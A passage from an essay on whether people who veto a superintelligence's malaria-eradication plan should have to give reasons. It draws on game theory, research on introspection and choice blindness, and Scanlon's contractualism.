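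Even the politician may not need to be consistent. In his earlier essay, Elster notes that you need consistency to deceive people about your motives, but not to persuade them. Neutral listeners may accept a good argument from someone they know to be selfish. A judge who applies only the shareability standard is in much the same position, because motives aren't part of the standard.

A reason requirement could even help an extortionist extract more. Elster observes that people tend to give way to someone who seems ready to suffer a loss rather than compromise on a principle. An extortionist who learns to sound like a fanatic may therefore get a better offer than one who openly says what he wants in exchange for his consent. This works only because some people really are principled and nobody can be sure who they are.

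### Should the hearing be public?

Making objectors give their reasons in public may discourage naked self-interest, but Elster thinks it also makes people less willing to back down, since they have committed themselves in front of an audience. James Madison, a delegate at Philadelphia, later said that secrecy had left members free to change their minds. In the French Assembly, where the public watched and interrupted, the debates were full of demagoguery. Elster thinks that closed debate is better than public debate and that arguing is better than bargaining. It's hard to have both, because secrecy encourages bargaining while publicity encourages arguing.

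The assembly that wrote Italy's constitution in 1946 and 1947 used both closed commissions and public full sessions. Damele describes how Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, co-sponsored a motion to keep general political programmes out of the constitution, then partly changed his mind in a commission after the communist leader Palmiro Togliatti criticized the motion. Damele thinks changing his mind would have been very difficult in the public assembly.

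The same mixture might work for vetoes. The ecologist could discuss a safer gene in private and drop her objection without embarrassment. But an extortionist would also prefer to make his demands in private, so the panel would need to publish any change to the plan and anything the objector received.

### Why words alone can't separate them

Suppose a panel listens to the ecologist and the extortionist, then upholds or cancels a veto. Both want it upheld. If one statement is more likely than any other to achieve that, both will make it, and the panel will learn nothing about which of them is sincere.

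Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk, because it takes no effort to make and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can be informative when people in different situations want different responses. A patient who says his left knee hurts is usually telling the truth, because he doesn't want an operation on the right one. The extortionist has no similar reason to be honest with the panel.

Evidence works differently, because a person can't show what she doesn't have. Suppose ten objectors each hold a report rating the plan's danger from 1 to 10, and no two ratings are the same. The panel can check any report but can't force anyone to produce one. The person with the 10 will show it. The remaining reports average 5, so if the panel treats a hidden report as a 5, the person with the 9 will show hers too. The same reasoning applies to each of the others in turn, except the person with the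 weakest report, who gains nothing by showing it. The panel can then assume that anyone who shows no report has weak evidence.

This works only if the panel knows that everyone has a report. If many people have none, someone who stays silent may be honest. Even if everyone has one, the evidence would show only that the danger was real, not why someone raised it. Once the ecologist publishes her data, the extortionist can submit the same data, and it will pass every check. Requiring evidence therefore stops him from inventing a danger, but it would not stop him completely if the plan had a serious danger for him to cite.

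### Does a veto encourage honesty?

Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether people share information honestly when a group needs unanimity to act. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2005, published in final form in 2006) found that requiring unanimity is bad for honest discussion.

In their main example, three jurors decide whether to convict a defendant. Each has seen one piece of evidence, which points to guilt or innocence and is right more often than not. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, and a less cautious juror wants to convict if at least one does. The jurors tell one another what they saw, then vote.

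Suppose that a less cautious juror has seen evidence of innocence. If conviction requires unanimity, what she says changes the verdict only when both of the other jurors saw evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. In that case she wants a conviction, so she should lie and say that her evidence pointed to guilt too. The lie is safe because she has a veto, and can still vote to acquit if the others also saw evidence of innocence.

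Under majority rule, lying can backfire. If the other two are also less cautious and both saw evidence of innocence, her lie will make them convict someone she would have acquitted, and she can't stop them. She doesn't know whether her colleagues are cautious, so she has to weigh one possibility against the other. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that she should tell the truth when

((1 − q) ÷ q)² ≥ p(1 − p) ÷ ((1 − p)³ + p³),

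where q is the chance that any other juror is cautious and p is the chance that a piece of evidence is right. If q is 0.6, the left side is about 0.44. If the evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, the right side is about 0.57, so she should lie. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the right side falls to about 0.31, so she should tell the truth.

They also prove the general result that when action requires unanimity, a fully honest discussion is possible only if everyone knows that the members would always agree once they had shared their information.

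The juror in this example lies to get action. In the malaria case, those keen on the release would have a similar motive. They might hide signs of danger to win over more cautious people, knowing that they could still veto the release themselves if the danger proved serious. An objector who owes no reasons can block the plan without persuading anyone, so she has no need to lie. The result therefore gives more reason to distrust reassurances than objections.

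A reason requirement would give some objectors a motive to lie, because they would have to persuade a judge. But it would also make false reassurance risky, because people who had publicly called the release safe would find it harder to justify a later veto.

Mathis (2011), in *Deliberation with Evidence*, reversed the result by letting people prove what they know. He found that unanimity is then the only rule that always promotes a fully honest discussion. An earlier working paper, *Deliberation with Partially Verifiable Information*, gives a certified document as an example of proof. The reversal makes sense because the others can't outvote a cautious juror with a veto, so she can refuse to convict until they show her their evidence.

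The two models also have different implications for whether people should reveal their biases. Austen-Smith and Feddersen find that full honesty requires some uncertainty about what other people want, so making everyone declare their biases first would be a mistake. Mathis finds that, under fairly general conditions, the same uncertainty prevents full honesty when people can prove their claims. It may therefore make sense to require the ecologist to declare who funds her research, since others can check her data. The case for questioning people about their motives is weaker when they can't prove their claims.

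### When the ground is a value

Neither result fits the religious objector well. She can't prove that species are sacred, so her position is closer to cheap talk than to the cases Mathis studied. But Austen-Smith and Feddersen assume there are no "dogmatic or partisan types", meaning that some possible evidence could change each person's mind, and no laboratory result would make her accept the release.

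They also assume that everyone agrees which way a piece of evidence points. Suppose scientists show that the altered gene will reach every mosquito on Earth. The mother will be delighted, because the plan is more likely to work, but the religious objector will be horrified for the same reason. The spiteful objector will also dislike the plan more, since he wants malaria to continue.

In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora studies elections in which voters sometimes disagree because of ideology. In his model, if the electorate is large enough, truthful communication before the vote is not an equilibrium under any voting rule, because if everyone else were honest, someone would do better by lying. Eight billion people are a very large electorate, so it would be unwise to rely on them to volunteer honest reasons. But his result is about voters talking to one another, whereas an objector would have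 to answer a judge's questions.

People can sometimes offer evidence that they hold a value, even when they can't prove it correct. The religious objector may be able to show that she has refused to kill insects for thirty years, including during an outbreak that made her ill. An extortionist who adopted her belief last week would have no such history. Unfortunately, a sincere recent convert wouldn't have one either.

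### How strict would the filter have to be?

Suppose that one person in a million is an extortionist, or 8,000 out of eight billion. If a filter passes 1 per cent of them, 80 will get through on average, and one is enough to block the plan. If each extortionist's result is independent of the others, the chance that none gets through is 0.99 to the power of 8,000, or about 1 in 10³⁵.

To have an even chance of stopping them all, the pass rate r must satisfy

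(1 − r)⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5,

which gives r ≈ 0.693 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 0.000087, or about 1 in 11,500. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to be about 1 in 156,000. It's hard to imagine a panel making so few mistakes by reading people's reasons, especially if it also wants to let sincere dissenters through.

Reducing the number of extortionists would help just as much. If only eight people tried, a filter that let through 1 in 12 would have an even chance of stopping them all. A reason requirement might therefore do more good by discouraging extortionists from trying than by catching those who do.

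But an extortionist will try if his expected gain is worth the effort. If he hopes for $1 million and has a 1 in 11,500 chance of passing, his expected gain is about $87. That wouldn't justify a week spent learning enough ecology to sound convincing, but it would easily justify a minute spent asking a language model to write the objection. AI could therefore increase the number of attempts even if its arguments were no better than a competent person's. If the extortionist hoped for $1 billion, his expected gain would be about $87,000, and even the week of study would be worthwhile.

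The system could make failure expensive, for example by asking for a $100 deposit that people lose if the panel rejects their reason. That would discourage someone with an expected gain of $87, but also a poor farmer who sincerely believed the release would ruin his land.

The calculated pass rate is also too optimistic, because extortionists can copy one another. Once the panel has accepted one wording, all 8,000 can use it. A single mistake by the panel can therefore let them all pass, and if the ecologist has already published a good reason, they can copy it without the panel making any mistake.

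A partial remedy is to group identical reasons and answer each once, as Resnick recommends for internet standards. If the superintelligence showed that the gene couldn't spread to other insects, every veto based on that danger would lapse. But a language model could rewrite the same argument 8,000 times, with different rivers and species in each version, so the panel would have to compare the substance of the reasons and not just their wording. Grouping would also help only if a good answer ends the veto.

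Paying the extortionists who pass the filter wouldn't easily solve the problem either. If 80 people pass and the superintelligence pays 79 of them, the last one can still block the plan, and malaria continues. Each of them therefore has a reason to hold out until last, when he can demand almost as much as the whole plan is worth.

### What does payment reveal?

A ban on paying people to lift their vetoes would remove an extortionist's motive without requiring anyone to judge his reasons, but only if he expected everyone to obey it. The superintelligence could follow the rule, but a government or a charity might still pay him secretly. So might the mother, who would probably sell her house to protect her child.

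The rule also shouldn't prevent the beekeeper from getting compensation for her hives. The superintelligence could pay for the damage it causes through a separate process, whether or not she vetoes the plan. She would then have no financial reason to block it, and if she vetoed it anyway, the panel would have good evidence that she was sincere.

Where payment is allowed, a demand that grows with the benefit to others is a better sign of extortion than a request for money alone. If the beekeeper's hives are worth $20,000, she should ask for roughly that much whether the plan would save a thousand lives or a million. An extortionist would ask for more if the plan would save a million, because other people would be willing to pay more.

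It also matters whether the payment addresses the stated problem. Money can replace the beekeeper's lost income, but paying the ecologist does nothing for birds and fish. If she accepts the money and lifts her block while the gene remains the same, her actions contradict the reason she gave.

A judge can notice such a contradiction without deciding whether the reason is good. Jeffers and Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, point out that people condemn hypocrisy for the mismatch between words and actions, whether or not they would condemn either on its own. A panel of atheists could therefore question a religious objector who sold her veto without deciding whether species are sacred.

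Even so, accepting money doesn't prove that someone was an extortionist from the start. The religious objector might block the plan with no thought of payment, then reluctantly sell her veto because her son needs an operation.

Refusing a deal isn't proof of sincerity either. In 1789, three radical members of the French Assembly offered a bargain to the leader of the moderates, Jean-Joseph Mounier. They would accept a second chamber and an absolute veto for the king if he made several concessions. According to Elster, Mounier replied that it was unjust to make concessions on matters of principle. But some historians think he also refused because he expected to win the vote anyway. He lost on both points, largely because some members feared for their lives.

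People can also be paid in favours, and many such exchanges are a normal part of politics. In Italy, the Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to say that marriage could not be dissolved. As Damele explains, they compromised with the communists by dropping those words from the draft and describing the family as a "natural society", a phrase each side could interpret in its own way. Togliatti, the communist leader, then told his party's members how to vote so that the phrase would pass. A ban on all exchanges would have prevented this compromise, although neither party was blocking the draft just to be paid.

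The panel could avoid some of these difficulties by asking objectors, before anyone makes an offer, what would make them withdraw their vetoes. The ecologist might say that she would accept a gene that dies out. If she later refused that gene and asked for money, the panel would have grounds to reject her veto, unless she had found new evidence. An extortionist would have to ask for money openly, choose a condition that the superintelligence might meet without paying him, or disguise his demand as something like the wetlands fund. In that last case, the panel could offer to support the wetlands but have somebody else run the fund.

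These tests don't work on the spiteful objector, because he doesn't want money. He can refuse every payment, and the panel may take his refusal as a sign that he is sincere.

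## What happens to people who cannot put their objection into words?

Honest people can fail a reason requirement too. The clearest case is the inarticulate objector to the mosquito plan. She passes the bare-statement standard if "it feels wrong" counts as a reason. She will probably fail the intelligibility and shareability standards, because nobody can assess a reason she can't state. The sincerity standard is also awkward for her, because she doesn't know why she objects. Yudkowsky's AI would have checked her wishes for muddle without asking her to explain them, but a panel has little evidence besides her words.

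A person who cannot put her objection into words may be less unusual than she seems. Some psychologists think most people often cannot state their real reasons, and don't notice because they can nearly always think of something to say.

### Do people know why they choose?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. A study of 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people favoured the right-hand end. The researchers discovered the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

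In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Learning a pair such as "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

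Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general beliefs about what causes what, much as an outsider would. In their best evidence, 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted nearly the same effect, so reading the scene with the description included did not make the first group's reports any more accurate.

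The researchers admitted that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stockings study, argues that sceptics confuse what causes a decision with the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper who doesn't know that the stockings' position influenced her could still know that she compared the fabrics.

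Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. In three of their five studies, people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. Other people saw all of someone's choices and were paid to describe them accurately, but they did worse than the person who had made the choices.

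The two sets of results are compatible because Morris and colleagues studied attributes that people knew they were comparing, while the stockings study found an influence that almost nobody would think of. An objector may therefore know that she cares about birds without knowing that she cares more today because the plan's summary mentioned them last.

A panel applying the sincerity standard would be fairer if it asked whether a person believes the reason she gives. If the stated reason must be the true cause of the veto, an honest woman who is mistaken about why she objects fails along with the liar who copied the ecologist.

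### Defending a choice you didn't make

People sometimes give reasons for a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in 2005 and called it choice blindness. Participants picked the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of women's faces and explained why. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time and had still not detected 70 per cent after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

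Their explanations also sounded normal. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and explanations of real choices in certainty, emotion, complexity and other features. A panel that read such a statement would have little chance of spotting the problem. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications of the effect with consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms.

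But participants may notice more than they say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, showed 41 people pairs of photographs on a computer and swapped their choice in eight trials. Participants mentioned 56.4 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers then revealed the trick and asked which photographs had been swapped, the total rose to 92.1 per cent. Participants rarely picked out an unswapped photograph, so they weren't just guessing. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised.

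Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Many of the other participants had assumed they pressed the wrong key. The experiment suggests that some apparent blindness is politeness or confusion, but it doesn't fully explain the original result, because it used no card trick and gave people more swaps to notice.

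Either explanation would be a problem at a hearing. An official might summarize an objector's worry as "you are afraid the insects will bite more", when she had said something vaguer about interfering with nature. She might adopt his version without noticing, or notice and defend it anyway because he seems to know how hearings work. The panel could then show that the altered insects bite no more than before and cancel her veto without having considered her actual objection. A simple precaution would be to let her read the record at home and correct it before anyone answers it.

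### Can giving reasons make a choice worse?

Having to explain a preference can also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others explained their choice of university subject. The ratings of students who gave reasons about jam had a correlation of only 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for the other group, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, with 243 students, those who analysed their reasons made course choices that agreed less with the opinions of people who had taken the courses.

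Students may reasonably disagree with experts about jam, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, asked people whether they were happy with their own choices. Forty-three women looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women first wrote down what they liked or disliked about each poster. Everyone then chose one to take home, with nobody watching.

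Ninety-five per cent of the women who hadn't given reasons took a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. The researchers telephoned them about three weeks later and reached 40. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied on average, judging by questions such as how much they liked the poster and whether they had hung it up. It may be easier to say why a cat is funny than why a Monet is beautiful. Wilson and colleagues think people giving reasons focus on features that are easy to describe, form a new opinion from them, and gradually return to the old one.

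These studies provide weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The poster experiment was small, and only one woman in the comparison group took a humorous poster, so we can learn little from it about which choices people regretted. According to the MIT Press Reader, most of the jam tasters gave their reasons after tasting all five jams, when they may have mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but that sample is too small to prove anything.

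Blocking a plan to end malaria is also a more serious decision than choosing a poster, and people should probably think hard about it. But given the studies, it is plausible that an objector who can describe the plan's benefits more easily than her unease may talk herself out of her veto, then regret it three weeks later. If the superintelligence has released the insects by then, she can't reinstate her veto. A panel could reduce this risk by asking her to confirm her withdrawal after a few weeks.

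The danger may also be greater for people who know less about the subject. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. If vetoes work the same way, the ecologist will keep her opinion when she explains it, but a farmer with no scientific training may not.

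### When every reason gets an answer

Moral convictions can be especially hard to explain. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes an unpublished experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues tested this with students at the University of Virginia. The students judged three separate stories about stealing to save a loved one's life, cannibalism, and sex between a brother and sister. They were also asked to drink juice into which someone had dipped a sterilized cockroach, and to sign away their souls after death. The researchers expected the students to argue calmly about the theft, but to reject the other acts and requests without being able to explain why.

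The story about the siblings became the best known. It specified that both consented and used contraception, so when a student said that the siblings' children might be deformed, the experimenter replied that there would be no children. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* explains that he challenged each reason until the student had none left. Haidt called the result moral dumbfounding. *Just wrong?* sets out his interpretation that the students' judgements came from intuition, which he described as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", and that any reasons came later.

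Critics doubt that the students believed the act was harmless. Contraception can fail, and in real life sex between siblings could damage a family in ways the story rules out. A student who privately disbelieved the story still had a reason for her objection, even if she had stopped repeating it to someone who refused to accept it.

The same thing could happen at a hearing about a veto. An objector says that the gene might spread, and the superintelligence says it won't. She raises other worries, and it has an answer to each. After ten exchanges she falls silent, and the panel records that she has no reason. She may not believe the answers, though. An experimenter can decide what is true in a story he made up, but a superintelligence can be wrong about the world. The panel should ask whether the answers convinced her before it treats her silence as a failure to give a reason.

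*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* gives another explanation for dumbfounding. People learn that a taboo act is wrong without ever discussing it, so they get no practice in saying what makes it wrong. The paper gives the example of a Scottish parliamentary committee that dismissed a call to legalize incest without any discussion. If this is right, people may be least able to defend the convictions that everyone around them shares. A villager who grew up where nobody would consider altering an animal has never had to argue about it, while a biologist who works with altered animals has probably done so dozens of times.

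### When there is no word for it yet

People who hold the same view also differ in how much practice they have in arguing for it. A lawyer's weak objection may sound more orderly than a strong one from a frightened farmer who speaks through an interpreter. The political theorist Iris Marion Young criticized accounts of democratic discussion that favour calm, formal argument over other ways of speaking. A panel that expected numbered points and citations would share this bias, even if it tried to judge only the substance.

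Sometimes even a fluent speaker lacks the words. Until the 1970s, a woman whose boss kept touching her at work had no widely understood name for it. She could call it flirting or say he was difficult, but neither would have explained why she was afraid to go to the office. If she resigned, she might have said her reasons were personal. Once women compared their experiences and began to use the term "sexual harassment", they could describe a wrong that many of them had suffered separately. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, which arises when a gap in a society's shared concepts prevents people from making sense of their own experience or explaining it to others.

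A powerful AI could plausibly cause harms that nobody has named. Suppose it takes over a town's decisions so smoothly that the residents feel they no longer live there in the same way, although their incomes and health have improved. If they try to veto the next stage, they may be able to say only that something is missing. A panel looking for measurable harm would find none, which might mean that no harm exists or that nobody has yet worked out what to measure.

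### Why shared silence is worse

When a person can't explain her objection, the consequences depend on whether someone else can. She may, for example, be worried about the same problem that an ecologist has found. If so, the ecologist's veto protects her, and her own failure at the hearing does her little harm.

Suppose that a plan would harm 1,000 people and that each has only a 1 per cent chance of stating an acceptable reason. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one veto succeeds is

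1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

The plan will almost certainly stop, even though the panel rejects about 990 honest people. The same arithmetic makes it hard to keep out every extortionist.

Now suppose that all 1,000 have the same objection and that nobody may have a concept for it. Let c be the chance that the concept is missing, in which case every veto fails. If the concept exists, each person independently has a chance p of explaining the objection well enough. For n people, the chance that at least one veto succeeds is

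(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

In each row below, a person chosen at random still has a 1 per cent chance of success:

| Chance that the concept is missing | Each person's chance if it exists | Chance that the group stops the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% |

Having more objectors doesn't help much when people lack the concept they need to explain their objection. In the second row, a million objectors would have the same 10 per cent chance as a thousand. An individual veto normally gives a group many chances to stop something that would harm it, but requiring reasons can reduce them to one.

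An auditor who checked only how often vetoes fail would miss this, because the individual failure rate is 99 per cent in every row. She would also need to check what the failed vetoes have in common. If 600 of the 1,000 unexplained objections came from people who fish on the same lake, someone should inspect the lake. The pattern would not prove that the fishermen were right, since a rumour among them could also produce it.

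### Some unexplained objections should fail

A rule that protected everyone who can't give a reason would also protect a great deal of prejudice. In the 1950s, many white Americans felt certain that marriage between black and white people was wrong, and would have struggled to defend that belief. If a superintelligence had proposed ending the laws against such marriages, any one of them could have blocked it under such a rule by saying that it felt wrong.

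Other unexplained objections have accidental causes. Someone who prefers the stockings on the right because of their position has not noticed anything better about them, and she probably wouldn't take her preference seriously if she learned what caused it. Similarly, a person might turn against the mosquito plan because she had a headache when she read about it. She deserves a chance to reconsider, but it is hard to see why a child should catch malaria because of an objection like hers.

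Dishonest people could also exploit the rule. "I can't explain it" is an easy lie because it makes no claim that the panel could check. The extortionist would no longer need to learn any ecology to invent a reason, and the spiteful objector could block the eradication of malaria without giving one.

An objection that someone can't put into words therefore can't be enough for a permanent veto. A temporary hold is easier to defend, because it gives people time to find out whether the objection rests on a real harm, a prejudice or a mistake. People would catch malaria in the meantime, so the hold would need a firm end date and some sign that waiting might reveal something new.

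### How others can help

An advocate could help the objector as a lawyer helps a client who knows that a contract is unfair but not which clause makes it so. The advocate would ask questions, look for experts and put the objection in a form that the panel could assess. But the studies of choice blindness suggest that a confident advocate may supply a reason that his client accepts as her own. To reduce this risk, he should give her several possible reasons, including some that he expects her to reject, and ask again a week later.

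The panel could also accept testimony in place of argument. A woman might describe how officials sprayed her village twenty years ago, which animals disappeared and what the officials said when people complained. She would not have to prove any general claim about mosquitoes. Others could then check her account and work out whether the new plan carries a similar risk. This would help people who have relevant experience but cannot turn it into a general argument. It can also be unfair, because a good storyteller may move the panel more than someone who suffered worse but describes it badly.

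The panel might use Morris and colleagues' method to learn about an objection without asking for an explanation. It could show the objector many pairs of imaginary plans that differ in whether people can reverse them, which species they change and who approves them. If she consistently rejects plans that nobody can undo, irreversibility may be what bothers her. She could then say whether that seems right. The method worked for homes and films, where people trade one attribute against another. It may work less well for someone who thinks a certain act is forbidden whatever she gets in return.

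More time would help if people used it to talk to others with the same worry, as women did before sexual harassment had a name. Just waiting for the answer to come is less promising. In one well-known experiment, 60 per cent of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after being distracted, compared with 25 per cent after deliberate thought. But The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers failed to replicate the result, and that a later study of almost 400 people found no advantage in distraction.

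Another proposal is to share the work of putting an objection into words. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that secular citizens should help religious citizens translate their beliefs into generally accessible language, by listening for anything in a religious contribution that they could restate that way. Applied to vetoes, this would give the mother, and anyone else who wants the mosquito plan to go ahead, a duty to help work out what its opponents mean. The mother has a reason to do this badly, so the panel might ask people with less at stake to do it instead.

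Translation can also lose the point of an objection. A sympathetic atheist might restate the religious objector's belief as a warning against destroying something irreplaceable. The superintelligence could then store the genes of every mosquito species and promise to bring back any that disappeared. That would answer the atheist's version, but the religious objector would still believe that nobody had the right to alter the mosquitoes.

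## What happens to sincere values that almost nobody shares?

The religious objector can easily explain why her belief that species are sacred rules out altering mosquitoes. A panel could believe her and follow her reasoning. But hardly anyone else thinks mosquitoes are sacred, including the mother of a child at risk of malaria. Whether the objector keeps her veto depends on how much weight people should give to a value they don't share.

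### The monument and the meal

In *Preference and urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued for discounting values that almost nobody shares, even sincere ones. He distinguished two standards for comparing a policy's effects on different people. A subjective standard relies only on those people's own preferences, while an objective standard also uses some other measure.

Scanlon gives the example of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. By a subjective standard, the man has at least as strong a claim to help with the monument as to help with food. But Scanlon thinks strangers have a stronger duty to feed him than to help him build, even if both would burden them equally. In Scanlon's view, the strength of a claim depends on what the interest is, and the man can't strengthen his claim by caring more.

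The religious objector might likewise accept malaria in her own family to keep a species unaltered. A panel could admire her for that and still rank her claim below the mother's, because protection from a deadly disease is urgent whatever a person believes. The objector could answer that the man wants help building a monument, whereas she only wants people to leave the mosquitoes alone. But if they do, the mother's child may die, which is a far greater loss than anyone would suffer by carrying stones.

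Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with the monument. A city could respect that claim by giving him a little stone, but a veto either stops the release or doesn't.

Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to using the argument against paying welfare benefits in cash. He says benefits are income that belongs to their recipients, so nobody should control how they spend it more closely than how others spend their wages. In his view, if monuments are a bad use of money, the state should ban everyone from buying them. The religious objector could similarly say that her veto belongs to her and that nobody may rank her purposes. However, her veto puts other people's children at risk, whereas a man who spends his wages on a monument goes hungry himself.

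Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using objective standards "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". We may call food urgent because we already think people owe each other food, and then use its urgency to explain why they owe it.

In *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), Scanlon accepts some of this. Measures of how well off people are, such as Rawls's list of income, liberties and other basic goods, leave out much of what makes a life good for the person living it. They cover only what social institutions are responsible for providing, and deciding what that includes is already a moral judgement. Scanlon thinks that's fine, as long as an argument using these measures doesn't assume the principle it is meant to justify. The religious objector can still ask why protection from disease is on the list and respect for other species isn't.

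The lecture also treats success in our main aims as part of well-being. Someone who works to save Venice or the rain forest has a better life if he succeeds. But a person who merely wants a distant star to contain certain elements is no worse off if it doesn't, unless he is an astronomer who has staked his career on it. So if the religious objector has spent thirty years protecting insects, the release would make her life worse, and would harm her much more than it would harm someone who had only just started to think about mosquitoes.

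Even this misses the religious objector's point, because she doesn't want the mosquitoes left alone for her own benefit. Similarly, Scanlon notes that the reasons for saving Venice have nothing to do with the person trying to save it. A panel that measured only the harm to the objector would be assessing a complaint she never made.

### Whose reasons count in Scanlon's later theory?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed a theory he called contractualism, under which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. This gives each person a veto only when her rejection is reasonable, which depends on what the alternatives would do to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a person can't reasonably reject a principle that burdens her if every alternative would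 burden someone else more.

Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time, without adding up the burdens of a group. The religious objector's complaint therefore has to outweigh only that of one person who would die of malaria, rather than those of everyone who would. Even then, it would probably lose.

Scanlon also limits people to generic reasons, which they have "in virtue of their situation, characterized in general terms". *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) points out that a reason can be generic even if only a few people in the situation have it. The man with a rare allergy to altered mosquitoes has a generic reason to object, since anyone whom a bite would kill has reason to avoid one. So Scanlon's theory doesn't dismiss a reason just because it is rare.

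Another of Scanlon's limits is a bigger problem for the religious objector. Scanlon recognizes that many people think it wrong to flood the Grand Canyon or threaten the survival of a species, simply because these things are valuable. He calls such reasons impersonal and doesn't accept them as grounds for rejecting a principle, because they don't concern what happens to a particular person. Her belief that a species is sacred seems to be this kind of reason.

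The philosopher Derek Parfit (2017) argued that Scanlon should drop two of his limits on the grounds for rejecting a principle, including the one that excludes impersonal reasons. If those reasons counted, her belief would at least be considered, but the panel would still have to decide how to weigh it against a child's life.

She could also restate her reason as one about people. She might say that everyone has reason not to want a power that acts for all humanity to do something they consider a sacrilege. Someone who reveres rivers or ancestral graves could say the same. Darwall writes in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that Scanlon thinks well-being matters morally because a person could reasonably reject a form of argument that gave hers no weight. By the same reasoning, she could reasonably reject one that gave her deepest convictions no weight.

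This seems right, but it isn't enough to uphold her veto. The pastor who believes that God commands him to heal the sick also has a deep conviction, which her veto would frustrate. The restated reason requires the panel to take both of them seriously, but it doesn't explain why protecting mosquitoes should take priority over medicine.

Generic reasons can also help people who don't hold them. In an example from *Generic Moral Grounding*, a mother promises her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter doesn't want it but keeps quiet to spare her mother's feelings. The paper argues that the promise still binds the mother until her daughter releases her, because people who receive promises typically want to be able to rely on them. Scanlon thinks the daughter couldn't insist on the machine once her mother learned she had no interest in it.

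If the paper is right, a veto based on generic reasons has a serious weakness. An extortionist could cite the reasons of anyone whose land the altered insects will cross, even though he doesn't care about those reasons. To exclude him, a panel would need to ask whether he holds them himself.

### What shared premises leave out

Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, thinks that rules requiring shared reasons are too demanding for believers. In an interview with The Christian Century, he said that Christians and followers of other religions may decide political issues by whatever considerations they find true and relevant. He also argues that a believer can't set aside her own perspective when she acts as a citizen, because her ideas about justice come from her faith. If she has to leave her faith out, she must argue as though she were someone else. Philosophers call this the integrity objection.

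According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory*, many believers think they have an overriding duty to obey God, including when they vote. They may therefore conclude that a rule against acting on religious reasons alone forbids them to obey God.

How severe this conflict is depends on the rule. The encyclopedia's version resembles Rawls's duty of civility. A citizen may vote for a coercive law because of her faith, as long as she reasonably believes she also has a plausible secular case to offer. The philosopher Robert Audi goes further and says an adequate secular reason must also motivate her.

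A requirement that reasons be both sincere and shareable would be close to Audi's rule. The religious objector would have to block the release out of concern for birds and fish, not just mention them while acting on her faith. This combination works best against extortionists, but it is also very hard on believers.

Critics of these rules add that secular principles are often just as controversial as religious ones, since many reasonable people reject utilitarianism, for example. The critics therefore want both sides to make the same effort: a secular citizen who can't persuade a believer with secular arguments should look for religious arguments the believer might accept. A superintelligence could follow this advice by checking whether the objector's scripture contains a duty to heal that might permit the release.

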